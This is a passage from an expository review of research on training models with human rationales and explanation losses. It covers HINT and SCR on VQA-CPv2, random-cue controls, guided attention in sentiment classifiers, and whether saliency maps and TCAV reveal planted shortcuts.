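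People can also use explanations to identify the shortcut, which matters when the right repair depends on what it is. The pneumonia data included asthmatics who died, and giving them more weight could have stopped the model from treating asthma as a sign of lower risk. But doctors thought asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so a model that treated asthma as neutral would still have been wrong. Caruana and colleagues could see this only because one of the models had a rule about asthma that they could read.

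## Do the gains depend on what people marked?

Training on rationales could raise a model's accuracy on a new test even if the marks were meaningless, because an explanation loss makes the training labels harder to fit and masking trains the model on incomplete images. A comparison with training on labels alone therefore can't show that the rationales helped. A better control uses the same method but replaces the human marks with irrelevant or random ones. If the gain remains, it did not come from people's judgement of what mattered.

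VisFIS and the attention loss that Stacey and colleagues applied to sentence pairs both pass this test, because they did worse than ordinary training when the marks were scrambled. Two earlier methods for visual question answering, HINT and SCR, fail it, although their reported gains were larger than those of either method.

### A test with shifted answers

A model can often answer a question about a photograph without using the image. In VQA v2, a standard dataset, giving the most common training answer for each type of question, such as "tennis" for "What sport", scores 32.1%. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the dataset so that this strategy would fail. They grouped questions that shared their first few words and their answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if the answer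 to both is "white". Each group went entirely into either the training set or the test set, so the most common training answer for a question type is rarely correct in the test. On the new version, VQA-CPv2 (CP stands for "changing priors"), the same strategy scores 8.8%.

HINT and SCR both start from a network called UpDn. It detects objects in a photograph, uses the question to set how much attention each one gets, and predicts an answer. Trained on labels alone, it gets about 40% on the VQA-CPv2 test.

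### How HINT and SCR use human cues

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used the human attention maps from VQA-HAT, the dataset in which people sharpened blurred photographs. Such maps covered only about 6% of the data. For each detected object, HINT compares the average human attention inside its box, E_in, with the average outside, E_out:

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the object scores 0.75. The model's own score for the object, α, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the object. Human and model scores are on different scales, so HINT compares only their order. It finds every pair of objects that the model ranks differently from people and minimises

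Σ |α₁ − α₂| + λ·L_task

where the sum covers the misranked pairs. Suppose people rank a baseball bat above the crowd, but the model's scores are 0.1 for the bat and 0.5 for the crowd. This pair adds 0.4 to the loss.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to attention weights instead of gradients left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that a network can attend to the right object without using it in later layers. When they hid objects one at a time, the resulting changes in the model's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with attention.

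SCR, short for self-critical reasoning, needs a set of objects that probably matter but no ranking. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, normally used six objects per question. If Sᵢ is the sensitivity of the correct answer to object i, again based on gradients, the first part of their loss is

min over i in the set of Σⱼ max(Sⱼ − Sᵢ, 0)

where j runs over the objects outside the set. It is zero when at least one object in the set matters as much as every object outside it. The second part deals with wrong answers that the model prefers to the right one. If a man is eating a banana but the model answers "hot dog", SCR penalises the model when the banana supports "hot dog" more than it supports "banana".

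SCR reached 49.5% with objects taken from people's written explanations, 49.2% with objects from attention maps, and 48.5% with objects named in the question or answer, which required no human explanations. The sets built from questions and answers contained only a little over half of the objects in the human-based sets, an early sign that the exact choice of objects might not matter much.

### Replacing the human cues

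In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with useless cues. For irrelevant cues, they replaced each human score s with 1 − s, so the methods favoured whatever people had ignored. For random cues, they drew each score uniformly between 0 and 1, either once or again on every pass through the data. The table shows averages over five runs.

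| Method and cues | VQA-CPv2 test | VQA-CPv2 training | VQA v2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, labels only | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random (fixed) | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| HINT, random (redrawn) | 48.1% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human | 49.1% | 75.9% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant | 49.2% | 75.7% | 59.1% |
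| SCR, random (fixed) | 49.1% | 70.0% | 61.4% |
| SCR, random (redrawn) | 49.2% | 69.6% | 61.5% |
| Penalty on all answers, no cues | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

Both methods gained eight or nine points on the shifted test, and the choice of cues changed the result by at most 0.2 points. The differences between cues were not statistically significant (p-values of 0.3 or more). That alone doesn't prove the cues equivalent, but with differences this small, human judgement can explain little of the gain. Any two versions of the same method were also both right or both wrong on 89–97% of the test questions, compared with 81–86% for a version and the original UpDn.

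The last row is a method that Shrestha and colleagues invented to test their explanation. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

L = BCE(p, y) + λ·BCE(p, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, applied to each possible answer separately. The first term pushes the scores p towards the correct answer y. The second pushes every score towards zero, including the correct answer's. This second term contains no information about the image, and the researchers applied it to only 1% of the training examples, yet it worked about as well as HINT and SCR.

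Every method in the table lowered accuracy on the training set by 6 to 14 points. Each also lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points on VQA v2, where the answer frequencies do not shift. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQA v2, but for that result they had also trained on the examples without attention maps. When Shrestha and colleagues trained only on the examples with cues, as in the VQA-CPv2 experiments, accuracy on VQA v2 fell continuously during training.

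### Why a penalty without cues helps

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model can read the answer from the image for 30% of questions. For the rest, it gives the answer that was commoner in training. That answer is correct for 80% of questions in the training data but only 20% in the shifted test. The model's accuracy is

- shifted test: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%
- unshifted data: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%

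If a penalty made the model guess evenly instead of favoring the more common answer, it would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% on both tests. Its score would rise by 21 points on the shifted test, although it would use the images no better than before, and fall by 21 points on unshifted data. If the model instead learned to read 50% of the answers from the images and guessed the rest as before, it would score 60% on the shifted test and 90% on unshifted data. Better use of the image should raise both scores, and neither HINT nor SCR raised both in these experiments.

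The results by question type fit this account. In VQA-CPv2, yes/no questions are more often answered "no" in training and "yes" in the test. Always giving the most common training answer for each question type gets 19.4% of the yes/no test questions right, close to the 20% in the example. The table shows where the gains came from.

| Method and cues | Yes/no questions | Counting questions | Other questions |
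|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, labels only | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, random (fixed) | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, random (fixed) | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| Penalty on all answers, no cues | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

Almost all of the improvement is on yes/no questions, where random cues did better than human ones. SCR's overall scores were equal with both kinds of cue, but on "other" questions, which have many possible answers and are hard to guess, it scored 2.9 points higher with human cues. The penalty without cues came within 0.2 points of that higher score, so human cues mostly avoided harm that random cues caused. The original HINT experiments were slightly more favourable, with gains of 2.9 points on "other" questions and 22 on yes/no questions.

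A model can reverse the training frequencies, which goes further than forgetting them. In the example, giving the answer that was rarer in training would score 86% on the shifted test. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), including all three researchers who ran the random-cue experiments, tried this on the real data in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. They drew answers at random, giving more weight to those that were rare in training. This scored 83.3% on yes/no questions without using the image, compared with 43.0% for a trained UpDn model.

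VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so many researchers used test accuracy to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. This favours any setting that reverses the training frequencies. Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 of the training questions and testing the same model on both those and the shifted test. One of their deliberately simple methods raised accuracy on the shifted test from 38.8% to 55.4%, but lowered it on the held-out questions from 64.7% to 54.2%.

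They noticed another possible source of the gains. The training questions with human attention maps happen to have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set, so a method that trains further on those questions may learn the new frequencies directly. Nobody had measured this effect. It could help HINT with either human or random cues, since both versions use the same questions. But a gain of this size doesn't require the effect, because training with the penalty and no cues still reached 48.2% when Shrestha and colleagues used the whole training set.

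### Human cues did change what the model looked at

Shrestha and colleagues found that models trained on human cues had the lowest share of correct answers that were badly grounded, but the share was still 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR. They counted an answer as badly grounded if the object that most influenced it was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

Where human attention maps were available, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and those maps was 0.01 for UpDn and 0.10 for HINT with human cues. HINT with random cues reached about 0.05, an increase that is hard to explain as learning from people. For SCR, the correlation was lower with human cues (0.03) than with irrelevant ones (0.06). Human cues therefore improved HINT's grounding a little, but this can't account for the eight-point gain in accuracy, because the gain also appeared without that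 improvement.

### Repeating the control elsewhere

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, repeated the test with inverted cues, and HINT's accuracy was almost the same, 47.2% instead of 47.5%. They also inverted the human attention maps in CSS, a method that creates altered training examples, and its accuracy stayed at about 58%. So a method that changes the inputs instead of the attributions may still not use the content of the rationales. Ying and colleagues later tried the HINT and SCR losses on their own shifted versions of three datasets. Neither loss did significantly better on any of the datasets than the best method without rationales.

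For text, the evidence is more favourable to rationales, although the gains are often smaller. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reports that shuffling free-text rationales also did harm, making models less robust. Joshi and colleagues found that general word lists worked about as well as individual marks, which suggests that marking each review separately added little. The lists are not a random control, however, because they still contain human knowledge about the task. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that using rationales to guide attention can help on text from other domains, but not consistently across tasks and models.

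Medical images provide less direct evidence. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to ignore everything outside regions that experts had outlined. In some of their data, disease was correlated with the hospital that took the scan, and this correlation changed in the test data. The training improved accuracy under such shifts, but networks whose attributions agreed better with the experts' outlines did not consistently generalise better. It is therefore doubtful that the gains came from using the outlined regions, but testing this directly would require training with irrelevant or random outlines.

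A better test would also make it hard to answer correctly without using the right evidence. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, found that VQA-CPv2 does not do this. UpDn answered 36% of its questions correctly with bad grounding and 14% correctly with good grounding. They therefore built a test that changes the relevant object but not the question. If the answer was "cat", they edited the image description that the model receives so that the animal became a dog or a bird, for example, and changed the correct answer to match.

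UpDn's accuracy was 40.1% on the original questions and 16.3% on the edited ones, and it answered only 3.7% of the edited ones correctly with bad grounding. Reich and Schultz then retrained it on image descriptions they had corrected to always include the relevant objects and describe them accurately. Accuracy rose to 64.4% on the edited questions but barely changed on the original ones (41.7%). They didn't change the training questions or answers, so this gain, unlike those of HINT and SCR, can't come from a change in answer frequencies.

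## Does a matching explanation show that the model uses different evidence?

An explanation loss trains a model to bring its attributions closer to the rationales, so a closer match after training is expected. The match shows that the model uses different evidence only if the model had no easier way to lower the loss, such as flattening its gradients as in the tanh(10·x2) example.

A simple test is to compute a second attribution with a method that wasn't used in training. If the model has started to rely on different words, this attribution should change too, because it estimates the same reliance by a different calculation. If only the attribution used in training changes, training has probably altered the explanation but had little effect on which words the model relies on.

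### Guiding the top layer of a text classifier

Ferreira and colleagues applied this test to sentiment classifiers. They trained each version 15 times, with different random seeds, on about 6,900 sentences from film reviews. A rule selected the rationale words using people's ratings of individual phrases. They measured agreement as the percent chance that a random rationale word scores higher than a random other word, so scores unrelated to the rationales would give 50.

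Guiding top-layer attention raised its agreement from 35.6 in ordinary classifiers to 78.6. But agreement barely changed for two unguided methods. DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole model, went from 58.5 to 58.4, and the input gradient multiplied by the input went from 50.7 to 50.6. For most unguided methods, the scores from a guided and an ordinary classifier were about as similar as the scores from two ordinary classifiers with different seeds.

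The one exception was ALTI, another method that covers the whole model, for which agreement rose from 59.0 to 64.5. ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention, which may explain some of the rise. On 50 Yelp reviews that Ferreira and colleagues annotated themselves, agreement rose only from 66.2 to 67.4.

### How lower layers can carry the old evidence

Suppose a classifier relies on a director's name, while the rationale for the review is the word "dull". In a lower layer, the representation at "dull" might take 90% of its content from the name and 10% from "dull" itself. If the top layer then puts all its attention on "dull", its scores of 1 for "dull" and 0 for the name match the rationale perfectly. But multiplying the weights through both layers gives 0.1 for "dull" and 0.9 for the name, so the classifier still depends mostly on the name.

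The results fit this account. Ferreira and colleagues calculated agreement layer by layer and found that guidance had raised it only at the top. Last-layer attention can mislead even without guidance. *VIGOR* (2026) compares attention with the relevant parts of images in models that process both images and text. The match is best in the middle-to-late layers and falls sharply near the end of the network.

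Attention rollout is an attribution method that does the multiplication in the example for every layer and accounts for what each word keeps of its own earlier representation. A loss on rollout scores therefore acts directly on the attention weights of all the layers, whereas a loss on top-layer attention affects the lower layers only through the representations they pass upwards, and so constrains them much less.

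### Forcing the whole model to agree

At first, guiding rollout barely changed rollout's own agreement, which rose from 27.9 to 28.7. Ferreira and colleagues had tried three moderate values of λ, the weight of the explanation loss, and chosen the one with the lowest classification loss. Much larger values lowered the explanation loss but raised the classification loss, more so for rollout than for top-layer attention. The two goals compete when the model has no easy way to lower the explanation loss.

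The researchers then turned the explanation loss into a requirement:

minimise L_task subject to L_expl ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest explanation loss they could reach by training on that loss alone. In this form, λ changes during training instead of being fixed in advance. It increases while the explanation loss is above b and can decrease once the loss is below b.

The table compares ordinary guidance with this constrained version. The first two columns of numbers show agreement with the rationales on film sentences, and the last shows the average F1 over four other collections of reviews.

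| Guided attribution | Agreement, guided method | Agreement, DecompX | F1, film sentences | F1, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Rollout | 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Gradient × input | 53.8 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Top-layer attention, constrained | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, constrained | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
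| Gradient × input, constrained | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

The classifiers could satisfy a strict constraint on top-layer attention without losing accuracy on film sentences, but DecompX still showed no greater reliance on the rationales. Constraining attention rollout raised agreement with the rationales for every attribution method and in layers throughout the model, so guidance can change the evidence a model uses. But F1 fell by about three points on film sentences and two on other reviews. Constraining gradient × input also changed the other attributions, though by less. Training was difficult, with only about one run in three reaching low values for both losses, and the results of those runs varied widely on new data.

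This doesn't prove that relying more on rationales is harmful in general. The constraint pushed agreement close to its maximum, and experiments by Zaidan and colleagues showed that words outside a rationale can also be useful evidence. A moderate shift towards the rationales might help, but DecompX detected no such shift under ordinary guidance. Ferreira and colleagues also tested only one task and one pretrained model.

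Ordinary guidance improved the average results on other reviews, by 0.9 points for top-layer attention. Much of this gain came from avoiding bad runs. On long film reviews, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 points to 2.4. This is useful to a developer who can train only one model, but it is hard to attribute the gain to the model using better evidence. Guiding rollout improved the average almost as much, although it hardly raised agreement with the human rationales, even for rollout itself. Agreement also did not predict which runs would do well on other reviews, even when the researchers measured it on those same reviews.

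### When an unguided attribution misses a change

An unguided attribution can also be wrong. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) guided the attention of BERT and DeBERTa on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection (deciding whether a text is for or against something). Their unguided method was SHAP, which estimates a word's average effect on the output across different combinations of the other words. Changes in attention did not carry over to the SHAP scores, much as Ferreira and colleagues had found with other methods.

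Guiding a model towards randomly chosen words often improved accuracy as much as guiding it towards human rationales. To find out why, Herrewijnen and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a model could fit the training data only by memorising it. Unguided BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps, but guided BERT did not, whether it was guided towards human rationales or random words. Guidance may therefore help partly by adding noise that makes memorising harder.

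Human rationales did have an advantage when the researchers planted a shortcut. They changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that sentences ended in exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They tested the classifiers on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed. The table shows F1 averaged over three runs. Guidance used a squared-error loss for BERT and an absolute-error loss for DeBERTa.

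| Model and share of training reviews with the shortcut | Test | No guidance | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25% | reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| BERT, 75% | unmodified | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| BERT, 75% | reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | reversed | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, 75% | reversed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The random targets never included the planted punctuation, so drawing attention away from it cannot alone explain the advantage of human rationales. Yet the SHAP explanations did not reflect this change in behaviour. An unguided attribution that stays the same is therefore a reason for doubt, but it does not prove that the model works as before.

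BERT's results with the shortcut in 75% of reviews also show that behavioural tests can mislead. On unmodified reviews, human rationales seem to have fixed most of the problem, but the classifier was still wrong on almost every reversed review. It had learned to use the sentiment when the punctuation gave no clue, but it still followed the punctuation when there was a clue.

### Clothes on photographs

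Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset to test directly what an image classifier uses. They pasted small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags onto unrelated photographs, varying the size, angle and position. The classifier has to assign each item to one of ten classes, and the item's outline serves as the rationale. They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background photograph associated with the label, or a colour tint over the whole image.

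In training, the shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. One test set kept the same correlation. In the other, the shortcut was still present but matched the label in only 10% of images, the chance rate for ten classes. As the correlation in training grew, ordinary networks did better on the first test set and worse on the second, so they were using the shortcuts.

Two further tests separate the sources of evidence. The foreground-only test shows the item on a plain background. The shortcut-only test shows the square, the photograph or the tint without the item, and always with the value that goes with the correct label. The difference between the two accuracies measures preference:

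Φ = A_foreground − A_shortcut

A network with 60% accuracy on the items and 90% on the shortcuts has Φ = −30 points. Ordinary networks trained with the coloured square did better on the square alone than on the item alone, even when the square matched the label only half the time. With backgrounds and tints, networks did better on the shortcut only when it was highly correlated with the label.

Dembinsky and colleagues then trained networks with each of the four VisFIS objectives separately. Sufficiency and uncertainty change the inputs, while invariance and alignment constrain the input gradients. The researchers measured plausibility as the share of total attribution that falls inside the item's outline.

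For a standard convolutional network, the input-changing objectives improved accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average. The attribution objectives increased plausibility by up to 14 points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Nearly all the benefit of changing the inputs came from the sufficiency objective, since the uncertainty objective rarely helped. Sufficiency worked best against squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, and was less reliable against tints, which masking cannot remove.

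Dembinsky and colleagues guided the plain input gradient and checked six explanation methods. Plausibility improved most for the three that use gradients and less consistently for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. An attribution method closely related to the guided one is therefore a weak check of whether the model uses different evidence, even if training never used that method.

The foreground-only test is somewhat unfair to the other objectives because sufficiency trains the network on items against the same plain background that the test uses. This may account for some of sufficiency's improvement. The test with random shortcuts avoids this problem because it uses complete images, and sufficiency did best there too.

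### Faithfulness is a separate question

If explanations became both more plausible and more faithful, that would be better evidence of a real change. To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in two orders, from the highest attribution to the lowest and the reverse. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. Their score is

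DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the model keeps its original prediction at step i when the most important pixels are removed first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same, but with the least important pixels removed first, and n is the number of steps. The cubed term gives early steps the most weight. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the eleventh a weight of one eighth.

Faithfulness did not rise with accuracy or plausibility. When the background matched the label in 95% of training images, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy and increased the network's preference for the item, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. When the square matched the label 95% of the time, the four objectives together improved accuracy, preference and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had shifted towards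 the item more than the network's behaviour had. The ordinary network's explanations could be more faithful because they correctly showed that it used the square.

### How the choice of λ affects the comparison

The accuracy gains are somewhat inflated for every method. According to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks with five values of λ and reported the result with the highest accuracy on the test with random shortcuts. A developer who didn't know about the shortcut wouldn't have that test. According to an appendix, however, they tuned λ on the validation set.

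Choosing the best of several results also tends to overstate the gain, because the best result may be partly luck. If five equally good settings differed only by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would on average look about 0.6 points better than it really was. An error of that size would matter more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8. The researchers did not use plausibility to choose λ for these comparisons, so the choice does not inflate the plausibility gains in this way. The contrast between large gains in plausibility and small gains in accuracy is probably real.

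### The right place but the wrong feature

Viviano and colleagues found a similar mismatch in X-rays. In one experiment, networks had to detect pneumonia in images taken from either the front or the back of the body. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases were imaged from one direction, while in the test data most were imaged from the other. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease.

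The table shows the AUC on the test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the overlap between the most important pixels and the experts' boxes. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Training | AUC | Overlap, input gradient | Overlap, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
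| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Pixels outside the boxes shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores outside the boxes. It produced the best overlap for the input gradient, the attribution it constrains, but overlap for occlusion did not change and the network did no better than guessing. ActDiff makes the network's internal representation of the full image similar to its representation of a copy with everything outside the boxes shuffled. It improved the AUC most, but overlap fell. The adversarial method also aims to make the two representations similar, using a second network trained to tell them apart.

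The overlaps are all so low that a difference of a few hundredths means little. The relationship between overlap and accuracy also varied from task to task. On artificial images where a box in one corner was the shortcut, networks with better overlap generalised better. When the task was to detect enlarged hearts and the shortcut was the hospital, ActDiff raised input-gradient overlap from 0.40 to 0.62 but the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.73. Shuffling the pixels outside the relevant region gave the best AUC, 0.77, with an overlap of 0.38.

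One possible explanation is that an attribution map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not what it detects there. The direction of an X-ray affects the whole picture, including the lungs, so a network could rely on the lung area and still use the direction. Viviano and colleagues point out that no method of this kind is guaranteed to remove a shortcut inside the marked region. Conversely, a network can learn useful patterns inside the region and respond to similar patterns elsewhere in a test image. The map then looks wrong even though the network has learned something that generalises.

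These methods reduced performance when there was no shortcut to remove. When pneumonia cases were balanced between the two directions, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60. The gains under a shift may be overstated, because the researchers tuned their settings on validation data in which the correlation was already reversed. They conclude that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation, but they tested only small medical datasets with large shifts.

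### Better targets and stronger guidance

Supporters of explanation losses can reply that these experiments used weak guidance or poor targets. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) provides some evidence for both objections. Replacing its standard attribution with a less noisy one raised accuracy on an unfamiliar photograph collection from 39.0% to 44.5%, and using more reliable target maps raised accuracy on another collection from 46.6% to 56.8%. R4, which penalises gradients throughout a region instead of at single points, also improved worst-group accuracy for Ghitu and colleagues. All of these results are gains in accuracy, so they don't depend on trusting an explanation.

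A target based on the causes of the label may also work better than a person's outline. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) trained networks to find the tip of a crack in metal, using the stress field from fracture mechanics as the target. On the most unfamiliar test data, networks guided towards the high-stress region marked exactly one connected area as the tip in 94% of images, compared with 86% for unguided networks. The guided networks' explanations also became more faithful, while deliberately misleading targets made explanations less faithful.

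However, small changes to a sound target can matter a lot. When the target faded gradually with the stress instead of having a sharp edge, the explanations again became more faithful, but the share of usable answers fell to 67% and varied greatly between runs. Talies and colleagues also had no labels for the unfamiliar data, so their measure counts the areas a network marks, not whether they are in the right place. The experiment supports the idea that a good target can help, but it also shows that faithfulness can rise while robustness falls.

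### Checks for a claim about evidence

Researchers still sometimes judge guidance by the attribution they guided. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* trains a classifier's attention to match human highlights and then presents that attention as the explanation. A closer match there is a good result if the aim is an explanation that people find convincing. To claim that the classifier now uses different evidence, researchers need to check more:

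- Agreement should also rise for an unguided attribution that works differently from the guided one and covers the whole model. The rise should be larger than the usual difference between two training runs.
- Accuracy should hold up when the shortcut is missing and when it points to the wrong label. BERT's results on film reviews show why the first test is not enough.
- Human rationales should work better than random or irrelevant ones under the same training method.
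- Researchers should choose λ without using the final test data. If the choice requires other data in which the shortcut fails, the comparison methods should have the same data for tuning.
- Results should include the spread over many runs and the accuracy on ordinary data, since a better average can come from fewer failures and a more robust model can be worse when nothing has shifted.
- A faithfulness test should accompany any explanation offered as evidence, but a high score can't replace the behavioural tests, because a faithful explanation may be pointing at the shortcut.

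## Can people discover a shortcut they did not suspect?

Someone has to know what the shortcut is before they can test a classifier on data where it is missing or reversed. Researchers who plant a shortcut know what it is, but a developer checking a new model usually doesn't.

Suppose a network estimates a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand. If the image has a hospital tag in the corner, the network predicts "pre-puberty". Otherwise it uses the bones. A developer who suspects the tag can check whether explanations for a few tagged images highlight it. Without that suspicion, the developer will look at ordinary images, and on an image without a tag, even a perfectly faithful explanation will highlight only the bones. If 5% of images have the tag, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no tagged images. When a tagged image does turn up, the developer still has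 to notice the tag and realise that it shouldn't matter.

### Networks with a planted tag, stripe or blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands (five age groups), X-rays of knees (five grades of arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag or a striped pattern to the training images of one class, or blurred the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not.

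They then checked that each network had learned the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the chosen class, then added the cue. The score was the fraction of these images that the network now assigned to that class, so if 90 of 100 images switched, the score was 0.9. They called a network defective if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The score measures behaviour, so it doesn't depend on any explanation.

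Next, they compared attribution maps from the two kinds of network, using SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Their measures cover three situations:

- **Known cue:** how closely the defective network's map of an image with the cue matches an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
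- **Unknown cue:** how closely the defective network's map of an image without the cue matches the normal network's map. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a developer.
- **False alarm:** how closely the normal network's map of an image with the cue matches the defective network's map or the ideal map. A high score is bad, because the map points to a cue that the network ignores.

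The table shows some of the results. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

| Cue, images and attribution | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm (defective network's map) | False alarm (ideal map) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hands, input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Tag, hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
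| Tag, dogs, input gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Tag, dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Blur, hands, input gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 | not reported |
| Blur, hands, guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | not reported |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they failed to reveal the blur even when the researchers knew to look for it. Guided backpropagation was the best method for detecting the tag when the researchers knew about it and the worst when they didn't, because its maps of untagged hands looked much the same for both networks.

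The unknown-cue scores for the input gradient are harder to interpret. A score of 0.37 is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two networks' maps differed. But the difference does not necessarily indicate a tag, and the maps of two normal networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much.

### Why false alarms matter

On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map matched the ideal map of the tag slightly better than the defective network's did (0.76 against 0.71), so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the network used it.

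A method that often raises false alarms can be nearly useless even if it rarely misses a shortcut. Suppose 10 of 100 networks rely on a tag, and a method highlights the tag for 9 of them but also for 45 of the 90 networks that don't rely on it. Only 9 of its 54 alarms, or one in six, are correct. A developer who tests every alarm wastes most of the tests, and one who acts without testing will usually reject or try to repair a network that didn't rely on the tag.

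Adebayo and colleagues tried two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, measures how much the score for a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as the wrist or a hospital tag. A linear classifier trained on images that the user collects finds a direction inside the network that corresponds to the concept. TCAV then checks whether moving in that direction raises the class score. It was less prone to false alarms than the maps, and it detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only anatomical concepts, the results for defective and normal networks did not differ significantly.

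Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. If a network relies on a tag in X-rays, the images that most influenced its prediction for a tagged X-ray are often tagged too. But to discover the shortcut this way, someone first has to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice that the influential images also have tags.

Choosing concepts automatically didn't solve the problem. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and tests the segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

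### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one group about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation. SmoothGrad, the attribution method in the study, averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image. The table shows the median answers.

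| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, defective model | Told, normal model | Told, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who knew nothing about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the defective model was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 without an explanation. The drop was statistically significant, so the explanations made people more cautious. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led people to reject the model.

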